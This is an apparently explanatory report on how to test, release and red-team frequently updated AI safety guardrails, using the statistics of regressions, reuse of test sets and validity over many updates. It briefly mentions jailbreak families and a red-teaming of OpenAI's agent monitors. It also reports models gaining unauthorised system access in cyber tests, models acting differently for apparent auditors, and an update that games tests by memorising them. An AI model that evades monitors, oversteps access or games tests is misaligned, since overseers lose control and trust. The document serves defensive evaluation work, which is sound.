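| 1 | **96.65** | 24.62 | 71.29 | 58.05 | 86.82 | 57.40 | 77.32 |
| 2 | 96.11 | **98.98** | 70.00 | 55.46 | 84.77 | 62.85 | 78.17 |
| 3 | 95.56 | 98.85 | **99.21** | 59.97 | 87.05 | 64.69 | 77.75 |
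| 4 | 95.23 | 99.36 | 99.61 | **98.61** | 87.33 | 66.61 | 73.76 |
| 5 | 96.41 | 98.99 | 99.21 | 99.03 | **98.44** | 68.67 | 76.95 |
| 6 | 96.24 | 99.12 | 99.22 | 98.20 | 97.87 | **97.00** | 76.76 |

Write R(k, i) for the score of version k on threat i, where version i is the one that first trained on threat i. After T updates, backward transfer is the average change on each earlier threat since the guardrail learned it:

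BWT = (1 / (T − 1)) × Σ [R(T, i) − R(i, i)], for i from 1 to T − 1

A negative value means that later training reduced performance on average. For Sangfor's guardrail, the five changes are −0.41, +0.14, +0.01, −0.41 and −0.57, which average to a backward transfer of −0.25 points.

Forgetting measures how far the latest score on a threat falls below the best score of any earlier version. The five losses are 0.41, 0.24, 0.39, 0.83 and 0.57, an average of 0.49. This average is about twice the loss measured by backward transfer because some scores rose after the first round and then fell. On gambling, for example, version 5 scored 99.03 and version 6 scored 98.20.

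Both results are good. Sangfor retrains each version on data kept from every round, which seems to preserve what the guardrail has learned about these threats. Yang and colleagues filled in only the diagonal of such a matrix for AdaptiveGuard, so the same calculation can't be done there.

### What the average hides

Backward transfer covers only the threats that the developer trained on, and it compares only two moments for each. Between versions 3 and 4, the score on the OpenAI benchmark fell from 77.75 to 73.76. By version 6 it had recovered to 0.24 points below version 0, so comparing the first and last versions would miss the fall, which matters to customers who used version 4. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) found a similar pattern in AI-written code. In three families of models, the gap between working code and secure code widened in the middle generation and then narrowed, and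 comparing the first and newest models would have shown only the narrowing.

Ming and colleagues also tested three published attacks, using sets with no harmless items. A guardrail cannot wrongly block anything in such a set, so its precision is always 100%, and F1 depends only on the true positive rate r:

F1 = 2r / (1 + r)

On LogicBreak, a published version of the symbolic-maths attack, the score fell from 78.20 in version 1 to 70.80 in version 2. Solving for r gives 64.2% and 54.8%, so the guardrail went from blocking 321 of the 500 attacks to blocking 274. The update, which trained the guardrail on false territorial claims, made it miss 47 more attacks of an unrelated type. Backward transfer doesn't count this drop because Sangfor had not yet trained the guardrail on symbolic maths.

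The guardrail also got worse at detecting a threat it had already learned. On CC-BOS, a published attack in classical Chinese, version 3 missed 26 of 500 items and version 5 missed 65. Over the same two updates, the score on Sangfor's own classical Chinese set rose from 95.56 to 96.41, so an auditor who relied on that set would have seen an improvement.

Even the +0.01 change on dangerous advice includes a regression on harmless items. The set has only 128 harmful and 56 harmless items, few enough to work out the counts from the scores. Version 3 missed two harmful items and blocked no harmless ones. Version 6 must have caught one or two more harmful items and wrongly blocked one or two harmless ones.

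### Sangfor's release rule

After each round of training, Sangfor's software applies a fixed rule to the F1 scores:

- It releases the new version if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and no earlier threat has fallen by more than 5 points since the previous version.
- It generates new training data if the score on the new threat is below 90.
- In all other cases, it gives the new version an extra stage of training and tests it again.

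An automatic numerical rule is much easier to audit than a promise to test thoroughly, but this one leaves a lot unchecked. It does not cover the general benchmarks, and even if it had, it would have allowed the 3.99-point fall on the OpenAI benchmark. It also does not cover threats that the guardrail has not yet trained on. In round 5, the extra training stage raised the role-play score from 93.46 to 98.44 but lowered the symbolic-maths score from 73.19 to 68.67.

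A margin of 5 F1 points is also wide for a guardrail this accurate. On the gambling set, version 4 blocked 353 of 357 harmful items and 6 of 399 harmless ones. If its successor had missed 37 harmful items instead of 4 and blocked the same number of harmless ones, its F1 score would have fallen by 4.9 points to 93.7, and it could still have gone live. Because the rule compares each version only with the one before it, small losses can build up over several updates.

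### Why F1 is a poor acceptance criterion

F1 also depends on the mix of harmful and harmless items, as the first section's example showed. On the gambling set, version 4 had a true positive rate of 98.88% and a false positive rate of 1.50%. The table keeps both rates fixed and changes only the share of harmful requests.

| Share of requests that are harmful | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 47% (the test set) | 98.3% | 98.6 |
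| 10% | 88.0% | 93.1 |
| 1% | 40.0% | 56.9 |
| 0.1% | 6.2% | 11.7 |

The first and last rows of the table describe the same guardrail. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a day with 100,000 requests includes 100 harmful ones. The guardrail blocks 99 of them, along with about 1,500 harmless requests, so only about 6% of its blocks are correct.

Live performance is probably better than the last row suggests because the harmless items in the gambling set were near-misses. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) warns that tests on deliberately difficult harmless cases can overstate the error rate on typical traffic, and recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible attack rates. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) found that if 2% of cases were attacks, one detector's precision would be 11.7% when all the harmless cases were ordinary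 and 3.9% when all were hard.

Acceptance criteria should therefore set separate limits for the true positive rate on each threat, the false positive rate on ordinary traffic, and the false positive rate on near-misses. These rates don't depend on the share of test items that are harmful, so a developer can't improve the result by adding more harmful items.

The tester also has to measure these rates at the threshold that customers will use. Shire and Kim compared two ways to detect whether changing the main model had disrupted a frozen guardrail. A check based on AUROC caught only 1.9% of the cases in which the false positive rate had at least doubled or halved. The other method used the scores of stored harmless prompts to estimate the false positive rate at the deployed threshold. It caught 91.8% of such cases and correctly cleared 89.8% of the rest.

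### Running both versions on the same items

Suppose a guardrail blocks 100 of 10,000 harmless prompts. After an update, it blocks 60 that it used to allow and allows 60 that it used to block. The false positive rate is still 1%, even though 120 verdicts have changed and 60 of those changes are regressions. Finding them requires comparing the old and new verdicts on each prompt.

*RADE* recommends reporting the share of verdicts that change between versions, here 1.2%. This share shows how many items need inspection, but it would make a poor pass mark. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) tested two compressed versions of one language model. One changed the result on 8.7% of items and showed no loss of accuracy, while the other changed 9.0% and lost a statistically significant 0.8 points.

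Some flips have nothing to do with the update. When Kübler and colleagues ran the same model twice with identical settings, 1.3% of its answers changed between right and wrong. Different chips or serving software raised the figure to as much as 2.8%, because tiny rounding errors add up. A guardrail that produces a single score should be steadier, since rounding can change its verdict only when the score is close to the threshold. A guardrail that reasons in text before deciding may be less steady.

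Such noise can look like a secret update. In a small manual study, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test on one day and failed a test for safe encoding on the next. The study suggests that the provider had changed its infrastructure without announcing it, but ordinary variation between runs could also explain a single failure. A tester can measure the noise by running the old version twice. If 20 verdicts change between the two runs and 150 change after the update, the update probably caused most of the 150.

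The auditor then tests whether the changes lean in one direction by more than chance would explain. In a second example, the update newly blocks 90 harmless prompts and newly allows 60.

| | New version allows | New version blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Old version allows | 9,810 | 90 |
| Old version blocks | 60 | 40 |

The false positive rate has risen from 1.0% to 1.3%. McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the items on which the versions disagree. If the update made the guardrail neither better nor worse, each flip would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. With b flips for the worse and c for the better, the statistic is

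(b − c)² / (b + c) = (90 − 60)² / (90 + 60) = 900 / 150 = 6.0

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so the rise is probably real. In the first example, 60 flips each way give a statistic of 0.

Kübler and colleagues use an exact version that tests only for losses. It calculates how often 150 fair coin tosses would give at least 90 heads, which is a little under 1% of the time. With about 20,000 test items, they could detect an accuracy loss as small as 0.3 points.

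A tester who knew only the totals, 100 and 130 wrongful blocks, would have to treat the two runs as separate samples, and the usual test for those gives a statistic of about 4.0, which is only just significant. The paired test is more sensitive because an item that is hard for one version is often hard for the other. Across 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that the paired test needed a median of 2.15 times fewer items.

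Pairing doesn't make a very small test reliable, though. In the first section's example, the updated guardrail caught eight harmful requests that it used to miss and missed four that it used to catch. The statistic is 16 / 12 = 1.3, so the apparent improvement from 90 to 94 could easily be luck.

### Margins and sample sizes

A developer should not pass an update merely because McNemar's test finds no significant loss. If an update newly misses three of 100 harmful items and newly catches none, the exact test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.125, which is not significant. Such a rule would also make it easier to pass by testing fewer items, because a smaller test is less likely to detect a real loss.

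A non-inferiority test, like the one for Fibresolve, avoids this by requiring the developer to show that any loss is smaller than a set margin. For paired results on n items, with b and c flips in the two directions, the standard error of the difference is roughly √(b + c) / n. In the example with 90 and 60 flips, that is 0.12 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval for the rise in wrongful blocks runs from 0.06 to 0.54 points. The update passes if the margin is 1 point and fails if it is 0.5. With the wider margin, the update is both significantly worse and non-inferior, which means that there is a loss but it is small enough to accept.

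The margin determines how many items the test needs. If the two versions disagree on a share p of the items, and the margin is m, the number is approximately

n ≈ 6.2 × p / m²

If the versions disagree on 4% of harmful items and the margin is two percentage points, the test needs about 620 harmful items. For harmless prompts, with 1.2% disagreement and a margin of 0.2 percentage points, it needs about 18,600. At these sample sizes, an update whose true loss equals the margin has a 5% chance of passing, and an update with no real loss has an 80% chance.

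In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) used only 300 labelled items to test updates to a small layer that corrects a safety classifier's verdicts. They updated the layer as new kinds of harmful content appeared. An update passed if the true positive rate fell by no more than 5 points and the false positive rate rose by no more than 5 points. With so few items, the measured true positive rate had a standard error of between 3 and 7 points. If the standard error was 5 points, an update that actually lowered the true positive rate by 10 points would pass about one time in six. Updates passed in 79 of 100 episodes, but the true positive rate improved in only 44 of those. A rule that only limits losses can approve an update that fixes nothing, so the criteria also need a minimum score on the new threat.

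For the most serious harms, a developer may want to claim that the guardrail almost never fails. If the guardrail misses a share p of requests involving these harms, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when n × p is about 3. By the resulting "rule of three", a developer who sees no misses in n tests can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below 3 / n. To support a miss rate below 0.1%, the developer needs about 3,000 harmful requests without a miss. If there is one miss, the developer needs about 4,700 requests in total.

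The rule applies to wrongful blocks too. Version 3 of Sangfor's guardrail blocked none of the 56 harmless items about dangerous advice, but its false positive rate could still be about 5%. The rule also requires the items to be independent. A set of 3,000 requests made by rewording 30 originals provides much less information than 3,000 independent requests.

Items that never flip add nothing to McNemar's test, so Kübler and colleagues suggest leaving out items that are unlikely to flip. They ran one model ten times with some added randomness, and the result never changed on 5,604 of 12,032 items. Dropping these items nearly halved the test, but it also removed about one in seven of the flips that heavily compressing the model caused. A guardrail takes little computing time to run, so the time saved is rarely worth missing regressions on items that looked safe.

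Testing many sets separately also makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent sets and a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, a harmless update has a 64% chance of failing at least one. Kübler and colleagues propose several ways to reach a single decision. Pooling all the flips works best when a loss is spread across the sets, while testing the worst set, with a correction for the number of sets, works best when the loss is concentrated in one. An update can make a guardrail miss one kind of attack while it still catches the rest, so the tester should include the second method. The developer should fix this choice in advance, along with the other acceptance criteria.

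### Inspecting the flips and deciding

Summary statistics don't show what the flips have in common, so someone has to read them. If 55 of the 90 newly blocked prompts are in Vietnamese, the guardrail may have learned to block prompts because of their language. Other flips may be misclassified because the labels are wrong. Reviewers should check the labels on flips in both directions, because if they check only the negative flips, every correction will favour the update. Preferably, they should do this without knowing which version gave which verdict.

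Testers can't save much work by reading only the flips that look risky. Sheng and Lu tried to predict negative flips from signals such as the model's confidence and the difference between the two versions' outputs, but no signal was best in every setting. On multiple-choice questions, which resemble a guardrail's choice between blocking and allowing, the new model's confidence worked well when the researchers already knew which items the old model had got right. Otherwise it was only slightly better than chance, so it is of little help with live traffic, where nobody has labelled the requests.

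Some regressions should block a release regardless of average performance. Hossain and colleagues' tool lets developers choose whether failing a given check stops the release or only triggers a warning. Developers should stop a guardrail update if it allows even one set of working nerve agent instructions that the previous version blocked, but thirty newly blocked harmless jokes should not be enough to stop it.

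An update can also meet one criterion and fail another. When Sandoval and Topcu retrained their classifier after the smaller updates had failed, its true positive rate rose by 6.3 points, but in four of five runs it blocked too many harmless items. Adding an updated correction layer brought the false positive rate back within the limit.

If an update fixes a serious vulnerability but misses some requests the old version caught, the developer can use both versions. Sheng and Lu tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. Of the three cases they highlight, only one showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points, because the old model also got some items wrong that the new one had right. A guardrail developer can more simply run both versions and block whatever either of them blocks, so that everything the old version caught stays blocked. In the example with 10,000 harmless prompts,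 the pair would wrongly block 190, compared with 130 for the new version alone, and every request would need two checks. That may be acceptable for a few days while the developers retrain.

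## Keeping tests valid over many updates

A guardrail can pass its tests at every update and still get worse over a year, because small permitted losses can add up. Developers can also gradually learn what the test set contains, so each pass is weaker evidence that the guardrail works. Statisticians who work on medical software have studied both problems, and much of their work applies to guardrails.

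### Small losses that add up

Suppose a guardrail starts with an F1 score of 98 on some threat, and each of ten updates lowers the score by 2 points. Sangfor's release rule allows a drop of up to 5 points from the previous version, so all ten updates would pass and the guardrail would end at 78. If the rule measured the drop from the original version instead, the first two updates would pass and the third would fail, because the total drop would reach 6 points.

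To succeed in a trial, a new drug sometimes only has to be not much worse than an existing one. If each new drug then becomes the standard for the next, a series of successful trials can end with a drug much worse than the first. Drug researchers call this bio-creep. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) looked for the same effect in simulated updates to medical algorithms. They counted an update as acceptable if neither sensitivity nor specificity fell by more than 5 points and at least one rose.

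In one simulation, every proposed update was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated. In another, the proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The table shows the average sensitivity of the last approved version.

| Policy | Compares each proposal with | Steady decline | Rise, then swings |
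|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Nothing, as it allows no updates | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Reset | The version in use | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Baseline | The original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| BAC | Every version approved so far | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Reset approved about nine updates in the first simulation. Each looked acceptable next to the one before, but performance declined over the series. Baseline prevented that decline but did badly in the second simulation, where the original algorithm was so weak that a version could lose most of its later improvement and still beat it.

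BAC ("bad approval count") did well in both. A bad approval is one that would be unacceptable compared with any earlier approved version, and the policy keeps the expected number of these below a limit (here 0.2) in any window of 15 rounds. Each test uses part of this allowance, which becomes available again once the test leaves the window. A variant called BABR also adds to the allowance when a version proves better than the previous benchmark, and it gave almost the same results.

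The stricter policy is slower to accept good updates. When every proposal improved both measures by 4 points, BAC averaged 75.3% sensitivity over the whole run, while approving everything averaged 79.0%, although both finished at about 80%. For a guardrail, that delay gives attackers more time to exploit a known weakness. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that BAC and BABR can't control errors indefinitely without greatly reducing average performance over time. As one alternative, they suggest a full review by human experts every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

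The FDA recommends comparing each modified device with both the original and the last modified version. *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), similarly recommends monitoring the cumulative effect of changes and, where applicable, testing them individually and together.

Comparing a guardrail update with only the original and previous versions can miss a large decline. Sangfor's original version scored only 21.56 on false territorial claims, and every version trained on them has scored about 99. If updates may score at most 5 points below the original, that score could fall to about 17. Applying the same limit to the previous version would still allow this decline over many updates. The developer should therefore also compare each update with the version that first learned the threat,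 or with every approved version since, as BAC does. This requires keeping the old versions in working order. Comparing only with the highest past score would be easier but slightly unfair, because the highest of many scores is usually partly luck.

Sangfor's loose rule doesn't seem to have done any harm in the six published rounds, when scores on learned threats fell by an average of 0.25 points. But Ming and colleagues report closing 14 new threats in two months. At that pace, there would be 84 updates a year, and an average loss of 0.2 points per update would add up to about 17 points. A test set of a few hundred items could not detect a single 0.2-point loss.

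### How a test set wears out

Passing a test can also be luck. Suppose a useless update has a 5% chance of passing. If the developer makes 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.05)²⁰ = 64%

This happens even if each attempt uses new test items. Reusing items adds another problem, because the developer learns something about them from each result.

Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who exploited repeated testing on the same data. The starting model was already the best possible one, so every change made it worse. The developer proposed 50 changes and learned only whether each had passed on the same 100 test cases. After a pass, the developer pushed the same setting further in the same direction. With a 10% error rate for each test and no correction for repeated testing,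 the procedure approved at least one inferior model in 75% of runs. By the end, the estimated improvement in AUROC was 0.02 or more, but AUROC had actually fallen by an average of 0.025.

That developer was trying to overfit, but an honest developer can overfit by accident. If staff build only on the ideas that pass, they are searching for whatever suits the test set. Automation speeds this up. In SESG, software decides whether a version passes, and a version that fails is trained further and tested again against the same thresholds.

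*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) studies AI agents that run statistical tests. One decided whether two drug products were equivalent, and another decided whether to launch a new feature in a shopping app. Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed an update to each agent in each of ten rounds. The agents were supposed to make a false claim of equivalence or improvement at most 5% of the time. Without the paper's proposed validation method, their false-claim rates reached 9.8% and 18.3%. With it, the rates stayed below 4.6%, and the agents kept 82% and 96% of the statistical power that the best valid updates would have given.

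They also describe the extreme case, an update that gives the right answer on every stored test case and the wrong one everywhere else. A guardrail could get a perfect test score in the same way, by memorising the harmful test items and allowing all other requests.

### Hiding the test items

The most direct protection is sequestration, keeping the test data away from the people and software that build the model. The FDA leaves the method to manufacturers but asks how they will protect the data from the time it is collected and keep it hidden during retraining. If they plan to use the same data several times, it also asks what will stop developers from learning much about the data and the results.

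Sequestering test items is harder for guardrails because many run on the developer's own servers. An auditor who sends hidden test items to the live service reveals them to the developer, who can log them. A guardrail that learns from unfamiliar prompts, such as AdaptiveGuard, might also train on them. The auditor needs a copy of the guardrail on a machine that the developer doesn't control, or at least a contract that bans the developer from keeping the requests.

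Sequestration also conflicts with the advice to read the flips, since a developer who reads them sees the test. One solution is to keep two sets, so that developers can study every flip in a development set while an auditor or a separate team reads the flips in the sequestered set and reports only a decision. If the auditor finds something dangerous in the sequestered set, such as working nerve agent instructions that the new version allows, the auditor has to tell the developer. The auditor then moves the item to the development set and finds a replacement.

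### Limiting what each result gives away

A pass-or-fail result reveals at most one bit of information. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows why releasing so little helps. If k bits can describe all the earlier results, at most 2ᵏ histories could have shaped the next version. A test that would wrongly pass a version with probability β on new data will therefore do so with probability at most 2ᵏ × β on the reused data.

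If each of 15 updates returns one bit, pass or fail, the developer could face any of 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 tests, depending on which updates pass. To keep the total risk of a wrong approval at 5%, the tester can divide 5% by 32,767 and run each test at a level of 0.00015%. The number of test items needed grows much more slowly than the number of possible histories. In the earlier non-inferiority example, where two versions disagreed on 4% of harmful items and the margin was two points, a single test needed about 620 items, and at the stricter level it needs about 3,000.

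This simple division is wasteful, and Feng and colleagues improved on it. When an update passes, their procedures add its share of the error allowance to later tests. They simulated a developer who kept retraining on new data and could run 15 tests on a set of 800 cases. Simple division approved an average of two updates, and reusing the allowance raised this to 4.5. Two further refinements, which rely on successive versions usually making similar mistakes, reached five and 5.5. The one that reached 5.5 required the developer to specify in advance an exact procedure for producing a hypothetical series of updates. The closer the real updates stay to that series, the smaller the correction. A guardrail's change plan could specify such a procedure for routine retraining, but hardly for responding to an attack that nobody has seen yet.

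The reusable holdout, by Dwork and colleagues, gives the developer more detail. An algorithm called Thresholdout stands between the developer and the hidden data:

1. The developer asks about some measure of a new version, such as its true positive rate.
2. The algorithm calculates the rate on the developer's own data and on the hidden data.
3. If the two are close, it only confirms this.
4. If they differ, the version has overfitted, and the algorithm returns a figure blurred with random noise.

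The algorithm adds noise so that no answer depends much on a single hidden item. Only answers given when the developer has overfit use up the hidden data quickly. The number of questions the algorithm can answer grows exponentially with the number of hidden items, n, as long as the number of times the developer overfits grows no faster than n². But Feng and colleagues point out that methods based on noise need either test sets too large for many fields or a great deal of noise. This is a bigger problem in medicine than for guardrails, because guardrail developers can often collect tens of thousands of labelled requests.

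Dwork and colleagues also propose SparseValidate, which relies on the fact that a long run of expected answers carries little information. If a developer plans up to 100 updates and agrees to replace the test set after the fifth failure, there are about 79 million different tests the developer could face. With no limit on failures, there would be about 10³⁰.

### Spreading the risk over all updates

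Limited feedback works only if someone knows roughly how many updates to expect. Sun and colleagues remove that requirement with an error budget that never runs out. If δ is the risk of ever approving a bad version, and δ₀ is a small part of it reserved for errors in the reference method, update number r receives

δᵣ = 6(δ − δ₀) / (π²r²)

The sum of 1/r² over all positive whole numbers r is π²/6, so the shares never add up to more than δ − δ₀, however many updates follow. If δ − δ₀ is 5%, the first update gets 3.0%, the tenth 0.03% and the hundredth 0.0003%. Before each release, Sun and colleagues freeze the new version and run it on newly simulated data from every scenario they want to cover. They release it only if the upper confidence limit for its error rate is low enough in every scenario.

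The table gives approximate figures for these methods applied to the same non-inferiority test, assuming that an update with no real loss should have an 80% chance of passing.

| Method | Updates covered | Harmful test items needed |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary test | 1 | 620 |
| New items for each update, with the 5% split equally | 15 | 1,260 each, 19,000 in total |
| One reused set, with only pass or fail released | 15 | 3,000 |
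| One reused set, replaced after the fifth failure | Up to 100 | 4,800 |
| New items for each update, with a shrinking budget | No limit | 740 for the first, 1,800 for the tenth, 2,900 for the hundredth |

Reusing a test set is probably worthwhile for old threats. However, the calculation assumes that next year's requests will resemble those in the test set. It accounts for developers learning the test, but not for attackers changing their methods.

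New items avoid that problem but are harder to get for a guardrail than for a statistical agent. Sun and colleagues can simulate as many datasets as they like because they know exactly what a false claim of equivalence looks like, but nobody can simulate next month's jailbreaks that way. Language models can easily write new test requests, but if similar models also wrote the training data, the test will have the same gaps as that data. A test written by Sangfor's models might have missed its one failure, an attack in a language those models wrote poorly.

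Developers can also save test items by approving a range of settings at once. Sun and colleagues show that if an agent can follow only a fixed set of analysis paths, testers need to check only one rule, which makes a claim whenever any of the paths would. The agent can then switch between paths without a new test. Similarly, if software may move a guardrail's threshold between 0.45 and 0.55, the tester can measure wrongful blocks at 0.45 and missed attacks at 0.55. Any setting in between will produce no more wrongful blocks than 0.45 and no more missed attacks than 0.55, so moving the threshold within that range needs no further test as long as the rest of the guardrail and the traffic stay the same.

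### Checking results as they arrive

After a release, an operator may want to check the results every day and raise an alarm as soon as they turn bad. An ordinary p-value isn't valid for this, because a tester who recalculates it after each item and stops once it falls below 5% will raise false alarms far more than 5% of the time. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) recommends e-values instead, which remain valid whenever the tester decides to stop.

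An e-value works like the winnings from a fair bet. The tester starts with 1 and bets that the update has made the guardrail worse, for example that 60% of flips will be for the worse. Each flip for the worse then multiplies the total by 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2, and each flip for the better by 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. If flips in both directions are equally likely, the tester can't expect to gain, and the chance that the total ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

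In the earlier example, an update newly blocked 90 harmless prompts and newly allowed 60. The total is then

1.2⁹⁰ × 0.8⁶⁰ = 20.5

which is just enough for an alarm at the 5% level. The exact version of McNemar's test gave a p-value below 1% for the same flips, so the freedom to stop at any time does cost some sensitivity. E-values from several tests are also easy to combine, since their average is itself a valid e-value even if the tests overlap. They don't repair a worn-out test set, though. The flips have to come from requests that the developer hasn't used to build the update, such as a random sample of new traffic.

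### When the test set changes too

If the developer changes the guardrail and the test set together, a higher score may only mean that the test has become easier. Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues at the FDA separate the effects of the two changes in *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026) by running the old and new versions on both the old and new test sets. The scores below are invented.

| | Old test set | New test set |
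|---|---|---|
| Old version | 85 | 94 |
| New version | 81 | 91 |

A developer who reported only the current score each time would show a rise from 85 to 91. Burgon and colleagues define learning as the new version's score minus the old version's score, both on the new set. Learning here is 91 − 94 = −3, so the update made the model worse. Potential is the old version's score on the old set minus its score on the new one. That is 85 − 94 = −9, so the new set is much easier. In one of their simulations with X-ray images, the model's best score also came at the step where the new data was least challenging.

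Their third measure, retention, is a weighted average of the new version's scores on all earlier test sets. The weight of each set is proportional to e^(−λt), where t is its age in updates and λ is 0.5 in their experiments. This makes sense when patient populations have changed, but it is risky for a guardrail because attackers can easily try old jailbreaks again. A set six updates older than the most recent earlier set would have only a twentieth of its weight, and for a developer like Sangfor, that older set could test an attack from last month. Guardrail developers should therefore report results for each old threat separately, or set λ to zero.

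### Retiring and relabelling items

Tests also go out of date. If a company decides to allow questions about lock-picking, a test that still labels them as harmful will count it as an error when the guardrail follows the new policy. Statistical guarantees can weaken too. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that the usual methods for controlling errors over many updates assume that the distribution of the data stays the same. In the simulations by Feng and colleagues, when the ranking of versions kept changing, BAC did worse than leaving the original algorithm alone. Its specificity averaged 68.7% over the run, compared with 71.1% for the original, because bad updates sometimes looked good for a while.

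The FDA asks manufacturers how they will keep their data relevant, what criteria they will use to remove obsolete data, and whether the reference standard has changed since the original authorisation. These questions matter because removing items from a test set can hide a regression.

| | All 400 items | The 340 other items |
|---|---|---|
| Old version blocks | 360 (90.0%) | 320 (94.1%) |
| New version blocks | Not comparable, as the policy has changed | 306 (90.0%) |

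The guardrail's score fell four points on the 340 items whose labels stayed the same, even though the old version scored 90% on the old test and the new version scores 90% on the new one. The old version was bad at catching lock-picking questions, and dropping them made the test easier by exactly enough to offset the drop.

To prevent this, the developer should revise the test set before testing the update. The developer then rescores the version in use on the revised set, and the update has to match that score. Comparisons with the original version should use only items whose labels have never changed, because the original was built for a different policy. The lock-picking items should move to the harmless set, to test whether the new version allows them.

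The right treatment depends on why an item no longer fits.

| Reason | What to do |
|---|---|
| The policy has changed | Relabel every item that the change affects, and keep the old label with its date |
| The label was wrong | Correct it, and check similar items whichever way the guardrail judged them |
| Developers have seen the item | Move it to the development set and replace it with a new item of the same kind |
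| The attack has become rare | Keep it, but report it separately from current traffic |

Whoever decides which test items to retire shouldn't know how the new version judged them. Otherwise they may be tempted to find a policy reason for dropping the ones it got wrong. The developer should also keep running the retired items and show the auditor the results, even though these items no longer count towards a pass. If the guardrail suddenly changes its verdict on 50 of them, the auditor can ask whether they were really obsolete.

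## Red-teaming a guardrail that keeps changing

A developer's stored tests contain only attacks that somebody has already found. A red team looks for new ones by behaving like a hostile user. If the guardrail updates often, the version the team attacked may be replaced before anyone reads the report.

### What a finding proves

If a red team gets nerve agent instructions past a guardrail on 3 March, the version running that day was vulnerable, even if a later update fixes the flaw. The developer can usually check within minutes whether the current version is still vulnerable by running the attack again.

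A failed attack is weaker evidence from the start. It shows only that particular testers, with the time and knowledge of the system they had, did not find a way through. Blocking 3,000 random harmful requests in a row would suggest a miss rate below 0.1% on similar requests, but attackers don't choose theirs at random. A claim that a guardrail "withstood red-teaming" therefore means little without the version, date and configuration tested, and the testers' effort and access.

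*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) gives most of these details. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, an employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and an employee of Redwood Research tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents for misalignment. They could read the code, the monitors' prompts and settings, and internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. They found several new vulnerabilities. Their findings apply to the system as it stood on or before 21 July and exclude changes OpenAI was then making. A report on a customer guardrail could use the same label, although this system isn't one.

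A guardrail's configuration includes the threshold, the policy text, the main model and whether the filter was on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic puts on its released models, so the incidents provide evidence about the models but almost none about how well those safeguards work.

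A red team that can see the guardrail's scores can find weaknesses faster than most outsiders could, so its success may overstate the immediate danger. But a team with only an ordinary account and two weeks may miss what a patient criminal would find in six months. It is better to test under both conditions, as long as the report keeps the results separate.

### Attack a frozen copy, then the live service

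At its recent pace, Sangfor would make about 84 updates a year, or one every four or five days. A three-week exercise against a service updated that often would test about five versions. If an attack worked in the first week and failed in the third, the team couldn't tell whether the developer had fixed the hole or the team had changed something in its own attack.

The red team should begin with a frozen copy of the guardrail. This matters most for a guardrail like AdaptiveGuard, which retrains on unfamiliar prompts. Without a frozen copy, the team's early attacks would train the guardrail to resist later ones, and the result would depend on the order of the attacks.

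The frozen copy can't reveal faults in how the developer runs the guardrail, such as a filter that is off for some users or an old version still running in one region. Only an attack on the live service could reveal these. The team should use ordinary accounts for that attack, since a developer could recognise an auditor's account and treat it differently, even by accident. The main model may also respond differently to auditors. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, describes research by the nonprofit lab Transluce in which models changed their behaviour depending on who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but answers to apparent AI lab employees tended to be more cautious.

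The team can send a short set of fixed prompts at the start and end of each live session to check whether the guardrail changed in between. If previously stable verdicts have changed, the team should split the session's results or discard them.

### Retest old findings more than once

After each update, the developer or auditor should retest every old finding, including those that earlier updates fixed. One try per finding is often too few. Even if the guardrail gives the same verdict every time, the main model may reply differently to the same attack, and only some replies will be harmful.

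Suppose an attack produced a harmful answer in 6 of 20 tries, or 30%, and after an update it fails five times in a row. If the update had no effect on the attack, five straight failures would still happen with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%. It takes nine to bring the probability below 5%. For a dangerous finding, the tester should run many more tries and check whether the guardrail blocked the attack or the model gave a poor answer. If the model gave a poor answer, the next model upgrade could make the attack work again even if the guardrail stays the same.

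### Hold back whole families

A developer who receives 200 working attacks will train on them. To check the fix, the red team needs attacks that the developer has not seen, but holding back a random half isn't enough. If the 200 attacks consist of five tricks with 40 wordings each, a random half will probably include every trick, so a guardrail that has only learned to recognise those five tricks would pass.

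The team should instead group the attacks into families by the basic trick they rely on, and withhold one or two whole families from the developer. If the updated guardrail blocks the families it trained on but not the withheld ones, the developer has fixed those particular attacks but not the underlying weakness.

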